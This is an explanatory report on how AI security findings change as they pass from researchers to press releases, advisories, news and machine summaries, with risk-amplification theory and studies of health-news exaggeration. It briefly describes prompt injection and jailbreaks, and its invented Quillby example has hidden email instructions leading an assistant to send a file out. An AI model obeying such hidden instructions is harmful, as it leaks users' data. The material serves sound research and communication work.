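# How AI security findings change between researchers and the public

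## How an AI security finding reaches the public

An AI security finding is something researchers have shown about the security of artificial intelligence, for example that a chatbot leaks private data when a request is worded in a certain way, or that a model can break into a test network. The finding includes the system tested, the conditions, the result and its uncertainty. Most people learn of it from a news story, a post or a paragraph from a chatbot rather than from the researchers' full account, after several writers have reworked it, often from one another's versions. Each step from researcher to public is a link. A distortion is a difference in meaning between the finding and a later account that would change what a reader believes or does. Overstatement presents the finding as more severe, general or certain than the evidence supports, and understatement presents it as less so.

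A headline can distort what the text below it reports accurately. During the encryption rumors of November 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing claims of a break in RSA, a widely used encryption method, but the headline said the agency "warns" of one.

### Four kinds of finding

Some findings concern a flaw in an AI product. A common example is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an AI system reads, so that the system treats them as its user's. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response center, lists 29 vulnerabilities that refer to this class of weakness. The newest, from November 2026, lets logged-in users of the program OpsTree REMS extract the hidden instructions of its chat assistant. The flaw is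 in that program, whichever model it uses. A working group that reported to the CVE Board, which oversees the main public catalog of software flaws, emphasized that most such problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. A writer who names only the model therefore risks attributing an application's flaw to the model.

Other findings are about what AI can do for attackers. Evaluators give a model a task, such as breaking into a network they have built, and count how often it succeeds. There may be nothing to patch. The result depends heavily on whether the model's safeguards were on, what tools it had, and whether anyone was defending the network.

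In a threat report, a company describes attacks that it says it has observed and that have already happened, usually without publishing the underlying logs. The doubt is about who carried out the attacks and how much the AI contributed.

AI systems now find flaws in other software and in the mathematics behind encryption. Anthropic (2026) reported on November 2 that it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 that had been patched. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a separate category, "candidates", as every distinct crash or hypothesis the model produced, before anyone sorted them. A reporter who gives the number of candidates as the number of flaws is therefore including unconfirmed guesses.

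The professions involved don't share a vocabulary. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. It defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and notes that safety engineers use the first term and security professionals the second. Calling a vulnerability an incident therefore presents a possible event as one that has already happened.

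### From the laboratory to the news feed

An AI security finding starts with a finder, which can be an academic, a security company, a customer, or now an AI system whose output people check. Finders know the test conditions better than anyone who handles the finding later. Under coordinated disclosure, they privately tell the affected vendor or authority before publishing. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD*, a guide from the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix. By the time the public learns of the finding, the finder and vendor have already settled much of the wording.

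When the public learns about a flaw depends on the disclosure deadline. Researchers typically give the affected party 90 days, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software, including with AI agents. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 90-day deadline for now. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, the company aims for 30 days if they are critical or high-severity and 45 days otherwise. Anthropic also generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users can update before attackers learn how the flaw works. This is a good reason to wait, but during those weeks outsiders have little with which to check a claim about severity.

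Information can be lost even earlier, on the form used to report the flaw. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. Developers told them that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (website, programming interface, another company's product) and the location. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Many researchers did not know these channels existed. Longpre and colleagues write that many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety rules, go straight to social media. Those jailbreaks reach the public without a vendor having checked them.

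The paper or company report is normally the fullest public account of a finding. Its writers know how many attempts failed and what they left untested. Academic authors want publication and citations. A security company also wants customers, and an AI company that publishes a threat report wants readers to see that it polices its own product. These motives don't make the work wrong, but they affect what goes in the title. CERT/CC's *Hype, Marketing, and Unwanted Attention* discusses flaws that received brand names, such as Heartbleed and Spectre, and concludes that a branded flaw is no more dangerous technically than an unbranded one. The attention a brand draws can force vendors to reorder their work.

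Communications staff write the press release. They know the finding from the paper or a briefing, and they want coverage. A caveat, meaning a stated condition or limit on the finding, takes space from the result and rarely attracts reporters.

The people who write the vendor's reply know things outsiders can't, such as how many customers run the affected version, whether the logs show an attack, and when a fix will ship. They also want those customers to stay calm. The vendor often has the final say on severity. Anthropic says it would generally defer to the software's maintainer when the two disagree about it. CERT/CC advises vendors to state the facts clearly and not to suppress what is already public, because suppression often backfires and shifts attention to the vendor's response.

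Government staff write an advisory, a public notice about a security risk and what to do about it, for the people who must install a patch or change a setting. The staff know what the finder and vendor have told them and what they have validated themselves. Because they want readers to act, the advisory will probably report the product name and the remedy accurately and leave out the trial data.

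Reporters work to a deadline from the release, a vendor statement and perhaps the paper. They want a story that is true and that people will read. Editors often write the headline and may have only the reporter's draft. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews research on AI coverage in general. In one British study from 2018, nearly 60 percent of articles were prompted by industry products, initiatives or announcements, and 33 percent of the unique sources came from industry, almost twice the share from academia. These figures predate today's chatbots and aren't specific to security, so they are weak evidence about a security story in 2026, but they show how much of reporters' material can come from companies.

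After that, anyone may retell the story. People repost it to inform, warn, or get attention, and many will have seen only the headline. An AI-written summary draws on whatever text the software retrieved. Its errors can lean in one direction even without a commercial motive, as an experiment with severity scores shows.

### CVE identifiers and CVSS scores

A CVE identifier is a catalog number for a publicly disclosed software vulnerability, such as CVE-2026-126767 for the OpsTree flaw. More than 530 organizations can issue one, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the issuer with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. Issuers may not refuse one solely because the technology is AI. They should not normally assign one to a method of evading an inherently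 imperfect detection technique, so some tricks against AI filters may not receive identifiers. If the evidence is still unclear after an honest effort, issuers should lean toward assigning one. Whether a flaw has an identifier therefore does not establish how dangerous it is. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said that a CVE record identifies a flaw but does not indicate whether to fix it first. The program has also designed a six-month trial, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, in which AI companies would issue identifiers for flaws they discover in other software. The trial requires reproducible evidence and human validation, and the supplier keeps the first chance to assign.

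The severity number comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 to 10.0 critical. In version 3, assessors fill in eight base metrics, including how an attacker reaches the system, what privileges the attack needs and how it affects confidentiality, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US National Vulnerability Database, warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk." The database's staff score only a flaw's innate characteristics, not whether anyone is exploiting it. When a vendor announces a flaw without giving any details, the staff assume the worst and assign 10.0, so the highest score can reflect missing information as well as a severe flaw. None of the eight metrics measures how often an attack works, which is a problem for AI products because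 the same attack may succeed on one try and fail on the next. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the database, announced that from April 2026 it would no longer routinely add its own score where the issuer had supplied one, after submissions rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025.

*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested how language models handle this scoring. Eight models rated 240 bug reports whose metrics the vendor and finder had already agreed on. With the best prompt, a model put 49.58 percent of the reports in the right severity band. Answering "medium" every time would have been right for 39.17 percent. The models overrated at least 45.4 percent of the reports under every prompting setup and 91 percent under the worst, although under one setup they underrated 47.9 percent. When given a worked example first, no model correctly rated more than one of the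 25 low-severity reports.

The models tended to read possible harm as actual harm and to assume the worst when information was missing. The US database also assumes the worst about missing information, as official practice. Feng and colleagues suggest that the models overestimate severity because one plausible route to disaster is enough for a high score, whereas a low score requires ruling out every worse route, which reports seldom do. The reports also contribute to the overestimates, since bug bounties typically pay more for severe flaws and finders routinely describe what a flaw could lead to. Most of the models were old by late 2026, and scoring a report is a different task from summarizing one. But in a small follow-up, a newer model inferred an account takeover that the finder had never claimed.

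### Six questions for any account

Whether an account distorts a finding becomes easier to judge when the reader puts the same six questions to both:

1. Which system? This means the product and version, and the model only if the flaw is really there.
2. Under what conditions? Settings, safeguards and the access the attacker already had all count.
3. How severe? What did the attacker gain, and from whom?
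4. How certain? The answer lies in the number of trials, who checked them and what evidence is public.
5. Has it happened, or could it happen? A proof of concept is a demonstration by researchers that an attack can work, without real victims.
6. What should the reader do? Sometimes the right answer is nothing.

An account can leave out a lot and still be fair. A reporter who writes "more than half the time in tests" for 30 successes in 50 trials has simplified the result without distorting it, because no reader would act differently on the exact count. But if an attack works only with an unusual setting switched on, and most readers have it off, leaving out the setting distorts the finding. The same omission can mislead newspaper readers but be harmless in a notice to specialists who will read the technical record.

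A journalist who accurately describes a reported flaw has not distorted the finding, even if a second team later shows that the flaw doesn't exist. The CVE rules allow for such reversals by letting an issuer reject a published record, with an explanation, if it determines that no vulnerability exists. Anyone who then repeats the original claim without mentioning the rejection does distort the state of the evidence. So a false alarm, a warning of harm that does not arrive, doesn't prove that anyone misreported the finding. The harm may have been a real possibility, or people may have heeded the warning.

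### An invented example

Suppose researchers test an imaginary office assistant, Quillby 4.2, after switching on a setting, off by default, that lets it send mail without asking. In 30 of 50 laboratory trials, hidden instructions in an email make Quillby send a file from a test mailbox to the researchers. They test no other version, know of no attack on real users, and advise people to leave the setting off. The attack's success rate is 60 percent, but with so few trials the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 72 percent.

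The researchers' employer, a security company, issues a press release: "A single email can take over the popular AI assistant Quillby and steal confidential files 60 percent of the time. Companies should have their AI assistants tested now." A government agency, drawing on the paper and information from the vendor, publishes an advisory: "Quillby 4.2 may follow instructions hidden in email, which could lead to disclosure of information. We know of no attacks. Update to version 4.3." An editor who has seen only the press release writes the headline "Hackers are hijacking AI assistants by email."

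The table marks each answer as changed or unchanged against the text its writer worked from.

| Question | Paper | Press release | Advisory | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which system? | Quillby 4.2 | Changed: Quillby, any version | Unchanged | Changed: AI assistants in general |
| Under what conditions? | Laboratory, risky setting on | Changed: no conditions | Changed: no word of the setting | Unchanged: no conditions |
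| How severe? | One file leaves a test mailbox | Changed: takeover and theft of confidential files | Changed: "disclosure of information" | Unchanged: "hijacking" |
| How certain? | 30 of 50 trials | Changed: a general rate of 60 percent | Changed: "may" | Changed: plain fact |
| Happened or could happen? | Could; no known attack | Unchanged: "can" | Unchanged: no known attack | Changed: happening now |
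| What should the reader do? | Leave the setting off | Changed: have assistants tested | Changed: install version 4.3 | Changed: no advice |

Some of these changes are harmless. The advisory gives a new remedy because the vendor has since shipped a fix, which helps readers. However, it omits the setting, which overstates how many people are exposed, and uses "may" for an attack that worked in most trials, which understates how reliable the attack is. The change of tense in the headline does the most damage because it makes a proof of concept sound like a wave of real crimes. A Quillby customer who reads the headline learns neither that the story concerns Quillby nor that an update exists. "Hidden email text made Quillby leak files in lab tests" is only three words longer, so lack of space doesn't excuse the wording.

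## Theory and laboratory tests of how warnings change in retelling

### The social amplification of risk

Experts and the public often disagree about how serious a hazard is. The radiation from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant will probably kill no one, yet the accident brought stricter regulation, stronger public opposition and less use of reactors worldwide. Many people show little interest in radon gas in their homes, though its danger is well documented. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a framework to explain both kinds of case.

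They took the word "amplification" from communications theory, where it covers both strengthening and weakening a signal. Signals, which are pieces of information about a risk, pass through "stations": the scientist who assesses the risk, the institution that manages it, public agencies, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, and networks of friends and colleagues. These stations correspond fairly well to the links in the path of an AI security finding, with the vendor as the institution that manages the risk.

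Each station receives a message and then composes a new one, so the message can change at either step. People take in only part of what reaches them, interpret it with rules of thumb, attach values to it and discuss it with their peers. What they pass on depends on their role and on what they think the next audience wants.

Scientists and agencies can strengthen or weaken a signal by choosing what to examine. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on a fumigant, ethylene dibromide, in food and groundwater because the public was already anxious about both. The agency knew that leaded gasoline also exposed many people to the chemical through the air, but the public heard only about food and water. Reporters strengthen a signal by repeating and dramatizing it, and every story on one risk draws attention away from others. Friends and colleagues shift a message toward what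 their group already believes. Kasperson and colleagues add that people find a statement more credible when they hear it several times, especially from different sources. Readers can therefore mistake a dozen stories rewritten from one press release for independent confirmation.

The framework also covers secondary effects that spread beyond the original event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25 percent. Competitors of an AI assistant could likewise lose customers after a scare about it. A reaction can also increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and startup are the riskiest phases of operation. When a signal weakens,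 people may never take precautions they need.

A common objection to the framework is that it describes more than it predicts. Almost any outcome fits, because growing alarm can be attributed to a station that amplified the signal and fading alarm to one that attenuated it. Kasperson and colleagues called their framework "fledgling" and left its predictive power to "the test of time." It is also unclear what gets amplified. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* asks whether the risk is "louder or riskier," meaning whether the coverage is out of proportion to the risk or the risk itself has grown. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is any "true" risk with which to compare a socially distorted one, which makes it hard to show that the public has overreacted to anything. Comparing an account with the original paper avoids this problem because it doesn't require settling how dangerous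 the flaw is.

Parts of the framework make testable predictions. Kasperson and colleagues expected a small accident in a poorly understood system to cause more concern than a deadlier one in a familiar system, such as a train wreck. If so, a minor flaw in an AI product should get more attention than an equally minor flaw in ordinary software. An experiment also supports the step from coverage to worry. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* reports that people who saw coverage stressing the risks of health advice from generative AI perceived more risk than people who saw coverage stressing the benefits. The effect was large, but the experimenters chose what coverage people saw, so the result can't show how often real reporters amplify risks.

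### Lost caveats and striking results

Warnings can also grow more alarming when everyone involved is honest and fairly careful. Take a caveat such as "only in a test network," and suppose the finding passes through four links after the paper: a press release, a news agency report, a newspaper's version of that report, and a post about the newspaper story. If each writer keeps the caveat with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that it survives all four is

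0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

If a finding passes through four writers and each keeps its caveat with probability 0.8, about 41 percent of the final accounts still carry the caveat. The figure is 66 percent if the probability is 0.9, and 13 percent if it is 0.6. Most findings have more than one caveat. If a finding has three, and each independently has a 0.8 chance of surviving each retelling, all three appear in the final account only about 7 percent of the time.

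In practice, some caveats are lost more easily than others. Suppose writers keep a plain one ("in the lab") with probability 0.95 and a technical one ("with write access to the agent's memory") with probability 0.65. The average is still 0.8, but after four retellings 81 percent of the plain caveats survive and only 18 percent of the technical ones. This is harmful in AI security because the technical conditions often determine who is exposed.

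The calculation does not account for writers who check the original paper. If the last writer does so, the chance of keeping the caveat returns to 80 percent, however many retellings came before. Losing a caveat can also make a finding sound more reassuring rather than more alarming. For example, if an account omits that the researchers tried only simple attacks, a product that passed the tests looks safer than the researchers showed it to be.

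Selective coverage can mislead the public even when researchers and reporters describe each result accurately. Kasperson and colleagues note that news media give disproportionate coverage to rare or dramatic risks. Suppose that 20 teams test the same attack on the same AI assistant, with 50 trials each, and that the attack's true success rate is 30 percent. Chance alone will scatter the results, and the highest of the 20 will on average be about 42 percent. If reporters cover only that result, the public will hear that the attack works about 42 percent of the time. Anyone who repeats the test will most likely get a result near 30 percent. Readers may then conclude that the first team exaggerated or that the vendor fixed something, though chance and selection can explain the drop.

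Larger tests reduce the error. With 500 trials per team, the highest result would average about 34 percent. Selective publication can also understate the success rate. A vendor that ran 20 small tests and published only the most reassuring one would, on average, report a success rate of about 18 percent.

A reporter who checks the original paper can restore a lost caveat but can't correct for selection, because the paper itself contains the 42 percent. Correcting for selection would require the other 19 results or a repetition of the test. Selection can mislead even when every measurement is exact. If reporters choose the most dangerous of 20 different flaws and describe it accurately, readers who take it as typical will still overestimate the danger of the rest.

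### The argument that security threats are systematically inflated

Some critics argue that security warnings are exaggerated because the people who issue and repeat them benefit from alarm. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2011) made this argument about the US debate over cyberattacks. They used the political science term "threat inflation" for attempts by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify.

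Brito and Watkins start with two warnings based on evidence that the public can't check. In 2008 a commission convened by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, declared that the United States was losing a battle in cyberspace. Two years later the bestseller *Cyber War*, by the former presidential adviser Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, described an attack that could kill several thousand Americans and cripple the country within 15 minutes. Brito and Watkins found almost no verifiable evidence in either work for harm on that scale. The commission appeared to rely on classified sources, and the book partly on anonymous ones.

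Another premise is that advocates merge threats of very different sizes. The commission cited the fact that outsiders probe Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. A probe is like trying a doorknob to see whether the door is locked, and amateurs can do it. Most of the verifiable attacks in *Cyber War* were floods of traffic that made websites temporarily unreachable. These attacks were real, but they don't show that anyone can derail trains or release chlorine gas.

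Reporters then repeat the claims without testing them. The CBS program *60 Minutes* attributed blackouts in Brazil to hackers, citing unnamed intelligence sources, and Clarke and Knake blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout there. The utility, the grid operator and the energy regulator investigated separately, and all three concluded that the cause was soot and dust on the insulators. Officials in turn cite the coverage. At a hearing in 2009, the chair of a House subcommittee quoted a *Wall Street Journal* article that said foreign spies had penetrated the power grid. The article's sources for that claim were anonymous US intelligence officials, so the chair was citing the press for a claim that had come from inside the government.

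The last premise is that alarm can be profitable. Defense contractors that expected cuts elsewhere were opening cybersecurity divisions, and communities in 18 states competed for the headquarters of the military's new Cyber Command, which was expected to bring at least 10,000 jobs. Brito and Watkins conclude that the popular picture of the threat was more alarming than the public evidence justified, and that it could lead to needless regulation and spending.

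Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that estimates of cybercrime losses can be too high even when nobody has a motive to exaggerate. Researchers usually estimate national losses by asking a sample of people what they lost and scaling up the average. If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims a loss of $50,000, that answer adds $50 to the average, or $10 billion across a population of 200 million. No other answer can cancel it out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. In a 2006 US government survey of identity theft with about 5,000 respondents, the researchers discarded two doubtful answers. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, making it about three times as large. Surveying more people doesn't solve the problem if victims are rarer than people who misreport.

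The statistical argument against any single headline figure for losses is strong, but Florêncio and Herley go too far in saying that errors in survey answers always bias the total upward. A company that lost $10 million and reports nothing pulls the estimate down sharply. Their own analysis of uneven distributions gives another reason that estimates can be too low. Using US wealth as a model, they calculate that a survey of 1,000 people has only a one in ten chance of including anyone from the richest 0.01 percent, who hold 11 percent of the wealth. If cybercrime losses are at least as concentrated, as the figures they cite suggest, most honest surveys will miss the largest victims.

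*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, replies directly to Brito and Watkins. It concedes that contractors had rushed into the field for the money. But researchers and practitioners had been discussing the problems long before the contractors arrived, and a danger can be real even if sellers profit from it. The reply also reports from experience in the software industry that when security staff can't show senior managers hard data, the managers discount the threat and leave the business exposed. Secrecy can therefore lead people to understate a threat as easily as to overstate it.

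Motives can also lead people to play down or exaggerate a security finding. A vendor that admits a serious flaw may lose customers or face lawsuits, and an official who confirms a breach at an agency may have to explain why nobody prevented it. Both have reasons to say "limited" or "no evidence of misuse" before anyone has investigated thoroughly. Thais (2024) argues in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that funding for AI research rewards people for exaggerating the speed and novelty of their work and playing down concerns about safety and reliability. An AI company can thus overstate how well its model hacks, which makes the threat to everyone else look larger, while understating how easily an attacker could turn the same model against its users.

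Brito and Watkins's own history of the Cold War fits this broader view. Around 1960 the Air Force and the Strategic Air Command, which stood to receive more missiles, estimated that the Soviet Union had 500 to 1,000 long-range missiles, while the CIA estimated 50. Official bodies erred in the direction of their differing interests. Brito and Watkins also chose mostly alarms that proved false or unsupported, which is itself a selection effect. A study of ignored warnings would look quite different and could include Clarke, who had warned two administrations about al Qaeda before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Their argument is a good reason to ask who gains from a claim, but it doesn't establish that overstatement is the more common error.

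Their demand for evidence that outsiders can examine is more convincing. They accepted Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as a verified threat because anyone with the skill could analyze its code. By that standard, a published proof of concept against an AI product deserves more confidence than a company's threat report that includes no logs.

### What happens when people pass a warning along

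Experiments can remove most of these motives and show what retelling does by itself. In a diffusion chain, one person reads a text and describes it to a second, who tells a third, as in the game of telephone. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, ran 15 chains of 7 to 12 people and analyzed up to the first 10 in each. The first person in each chain had 18 minutes to read six media articles about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety was disputed. The experimenters then shut the computer down, so nobody later in the chain could consult the articles. Participants talked two at a time, for as long as they liked.

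The researchers broke the recorded conversations into 61 possible units of information and followed each from one speaker to the next. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 units, of which 13 reached the second conversation and 3 reached the end, all of them altered. Participants also introduced seven units that the first speaker had not mentioned, and two of those survived. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the first two positions and then settled at about 20 percent per link. That rate matches the 0.8 in the caveat calculation, but the calculation underestimates losses at the early links, where a finding has the most detail to lose.

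The chains also became less alike. At the first position, an average of 53 percent of the units in one chain were missing from another. By the tenth, the average was 87 percent, and different groups were discussing different things, such as breast-feeding or Greenpeace protests.

Alarming statements survived better than reassuring ones. According to the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted, the tenth speaker made about 24 percent as many negative statements as the first, but only 11 percent as many positive ones. Speakers tended to filter the message to fit their own opinions, and listeners' opinions moved toward the tone of what they heard. In computer simulations, a neutral message grew more alarming in a worried group. It can become more reassuring in an unworried group, so retelling can also understate a risk when people start out confident that a technology is safe.

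Some of the alarm in a retold warning comes from the original text. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (Popovic, Bentele and colleagues, 2020) reused the triclosan articles and found that about 80 percent of the statements that took a side were negative. In the experiment, each participant wrote one message for someone else. Among participants who had not first taken a stress test, this single retelling removed neutral information without tilting the balance toward danger. Negative statements rose from 36 to 43 percent of the text, but positive statements also rose, from 9 to 13 percent. Among statements that took a side, the negative share was about 77 percent, slightly lower than in the articles. Participants who had just given a speech and done mental arithmetic before an audience passed on even less alarm.

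In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) started with a text containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. They ran 14 chains with eight positions each, seven on nuclear energy, which people tend to dread, and seven on food additives, which worry them less. The 154 participants communicated in writing. At each link, a statement had a 37 percent chance of disappearing if it was about nuclear energy and a 35 percent chance if it was about additives. If caveats disappeared at those rates, about 17 percent would survive four links. The rates for new statements were 45 percent for nuclear energy and 37 percent for additives, and the rates for altered statements were 43 percent for nuclear energy and 46 percent for additives. Messages about nuclear energy became more negative along the chain, while those about additives showed no statistically significant trend.

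Jagiello and Hills also tested whether reading the original text reverses these changes. They split every chain at the sixth position. In one branch the sixth person read only the previous message, and in the other that person also read the original articles. The rate of altered statements was 20 percent among people who read the articles and 61 percent among those who didn't. Those who read the articles also added more material (78 percent against 41 percent), presumably because much of it came from the articles. But their messages about nuclear energy were still significantly more negative than at the start of the chain, and not significantly less negative than in the other branch. With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, a writer who has just read an alarming account may get the facts right from the original and keep the alarm,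 so someone checking an AI security story against the paper should probably read the paper first.

People who rated themselves as knowing more about the topic changed their opinion less after an alarming message. They also passed on fewer negative statements about food additives, but this effect was not statistically significant for nuclear energy.

Reassurance can also spread further than a warning. In the network experiment *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, participants could send their neighbors "safe" or "danger" signals before a possible disaster. When the disaster was coming, false "safe" signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, and warnings spread further only in later rounds. People who had never faced the situation thus tended to understate the danger, which is worrying when an attack is of a new kind.

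None of these experiments used professional writers. Most participants in Jagiello and Hills's chains were in their early twenties, and they took part for a chance to win a £20 voucher. They had no editor and no reputation to protect. A reporter can consult the paper while writing and call the researchers, which should preserve more caveats than retelling from memory. But reporters and press officers also compete for attention, so they may deliberately drop caveats that a participant would forget. These experiments can't show which influence is stronger, and the net effect can only be measured by comparing real papers, press releases and news stories.

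The error rates also can't be applied to AI security findings. Moussaïd and colleagues counted any difference or imprecision between one speaker and the next as a distortion, including changes that would affect nobody's beliefs or actions. The chains included no vendor to dispute a claim. Newsrooms ignore most of the findings that reach them, but every participant had to pass something on, so the experiments leave out the decision whether to report a finding at all.

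## Comparisons of papers, press releases, news and machine summaries

### Health research and its press releases

Most studies that compare papers with their press releases and news coverage are about health. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) covers 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities in 2011, the papers behind them and 668 news stories. The researchers looked for advice stronger than the paper's, causal claims based on correlations, and conclusions about people based on work with animals, cells or simulations. For instance, if a paper reports that wine drinkers have more cancer, a release saying that wine raises the risk of cancer counts as exaggerated, because wine drinkers may differ from other people in other ways.

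| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| People from non-human research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Combining these rates with the number of stories in each group gives a rough estimate that 70 to 86 percent of the exaggerated stories, depending on the type of exaggeration, followed a press release that was already exaggerated. Reporters added less exaggeration than their reputation suggests, but they rarely corrected what they received. Scientists share responsibility with press officers, since they usually help draft the releases and approve them.

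Exaggeration did not clearly increase news coverage. Of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57 percent led to at least one news story, compared with 50 percent of the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

Sumner and colleagues used each paper as the baseline without assuming that it was right. If a paper oversold its result, they counted a release that repeated the claim as accurate, so their rates of exaggeration are probably too low. They also counted only accounts that went further than the paper, so the study doesn't measure how often coverage understates a finding.

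### A trial with altered press releases

The comparison can't prove that exaggerated press releases cause exaggerated news. A press officer and a reporter might both read a paper linking wine to cancer and independently write that wine causes cancer.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, dealt with this problem by intervening before journalists saw the releases. They randomly assigned 312 draft releases from nine British press offices to four groups. In one group they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may" for a correlation and a plain causal verb for an experiment. In another they inserted a statement of what the study could show about cause and effect. A third group got both changes, and a control group got only a synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage." The press offices could accept, edit or reject any suggestion. Coders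 who didn't know which group a release belonged to then examined 2,257 news items.

Random assignment makes the trial better evidence of cause than the earlier comparison. It spreads the papers that writers are likely to exaggerate roughly evenly across the groups, so if the news differs between groups by more than chance would explain, the suggestions must have caused the difference.

Headlines matched the evidence slightly more often when the researchers had suggested better wording (56 percent) than when they hadn't (52 percent), a statistically significant difference. The differences for the main claims in the text (62 against 60 percent) and for statements about causality (15 against 10 percent) were not significant. When Adams and colleagues sorted the news by the final wording of each release, the gaps were much larger for both headlines (60 against 32 percent) and statements about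 causality (20 against less than 1 percent). But the press offices had chosen that wording, so this comparison loses the benefit of random assignment.

The small and the large effects are compatible. Many drafts were already cautious, and press offices turned down many suggestions, so the groups ended up with similar releases. About 40 percent of releases contained a statement about causality when the researchers had proposed one, compared with 17 percent when they hadn't. If such a statement in a release raises the chance of one in the news by 20 percentage points, this 23-point gap between the releases should produce a gap of almost 5 points in the news (0.23 × 20). The trial found a gap of 5 points. This agreement makes a real effect more believable, though a difference of that size could still be due to chance.

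Even when a press release contained a statement about study design, four out of five news items left it out. The earlier calculation about lost caveats assumed instead that four out of five writers would keep each one. Statements about study design are technical, but so are many of the conditions on an AI security finding.

In the trial, releases got news coverage 55 percent of the time whether or not the researchers had suggested more careful claims, which offers some reassurance to press officers who fear that caution reduces coverage. Press releases may also have become more careful before the trial began. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found exaggerated causal claims in 28 percent of releases from 2014 and 13 percent of those from 2015, after Sumner and colleagues had published. The drop may have had other causes, and the smaller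 drop in the news was not statistically significant.

### From health to computing and security

There is less evidence on computer science. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) paired 800 findings from papers in medicine, biology, psychology and computer science with sentences about them from news stories and tweets. People with a degree in the field or a related one rated the sentences. In computer science, 43.5 percent of the reported findings sounded more certain than the original, compared with 29.1 percent in medicine. Causal claims grew stronger in 18.5 percent of the computer science pairs and 14.1 percent of the medical ones. But 30.4 percent of the computer science findings became more specific, the highest share of the four fields.

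These percentages are unreliable because raters agreed little about certainty in the computing pairs, scoring 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When raters disagree that much about a single sentence, some of the apparent changes between two sentences will come from the raters rather than the text. The study is reasonable evidence that distortion is at least as common in computing as in medicine, but it can't establish that distortion is 50% more common.

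It also counted changes in the other direction, which Sumner and colleagues did not. Of the findings that papers stated as certain, 15 percent were reported as uncertain, and of those stated as uncertain, 13 percent were reported as certain. In *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022) found that press releases and science and technology outlets changed findings less than general news outlets did. They also found that the media tend to exaggerate findings from the limitations sections of papers.

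Interviews give some idea of how the changes happen. For *Disseminating Research News in HCI*, Smith, Nevarez and Zhu (2020) interviewed 12 researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. All 12 could name at least one time they thought the media had misrepresented their work. Several had only built a prototype or described a possible app, then saw it presented as a finished product. One knew while talking to a reporter that the reporter had already settled on the story and wanted only the worst possible outcomes. The researcher described them and said they hardly ever occur, but the article left out that qualification. Another saw one news agency story republished in 20 or 30 nearly identical versions, some of which reported a possibility as a fact.

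The researchers interviewed also blamed themselves for mistakes such as not telling reporters how small an effect was. Smith and colleagues did not interview journalists or press officers, who might remember the same episodes differently. Still, something similar to the prototype stories can happen in security, where a proof of concept can be reported as an attack in progress.

Some of the health research probably applies to AI security, because findings reach the public by a similar route. There is no obvious reason for reporters to correct a security company's release more often than a university's. If a release omits a condition on a finding, the news will probably omit it too. The percentages from the health research don't apply to AI security, and the reassuring result about coverage may not either, since a security company wants customers as well as readers.

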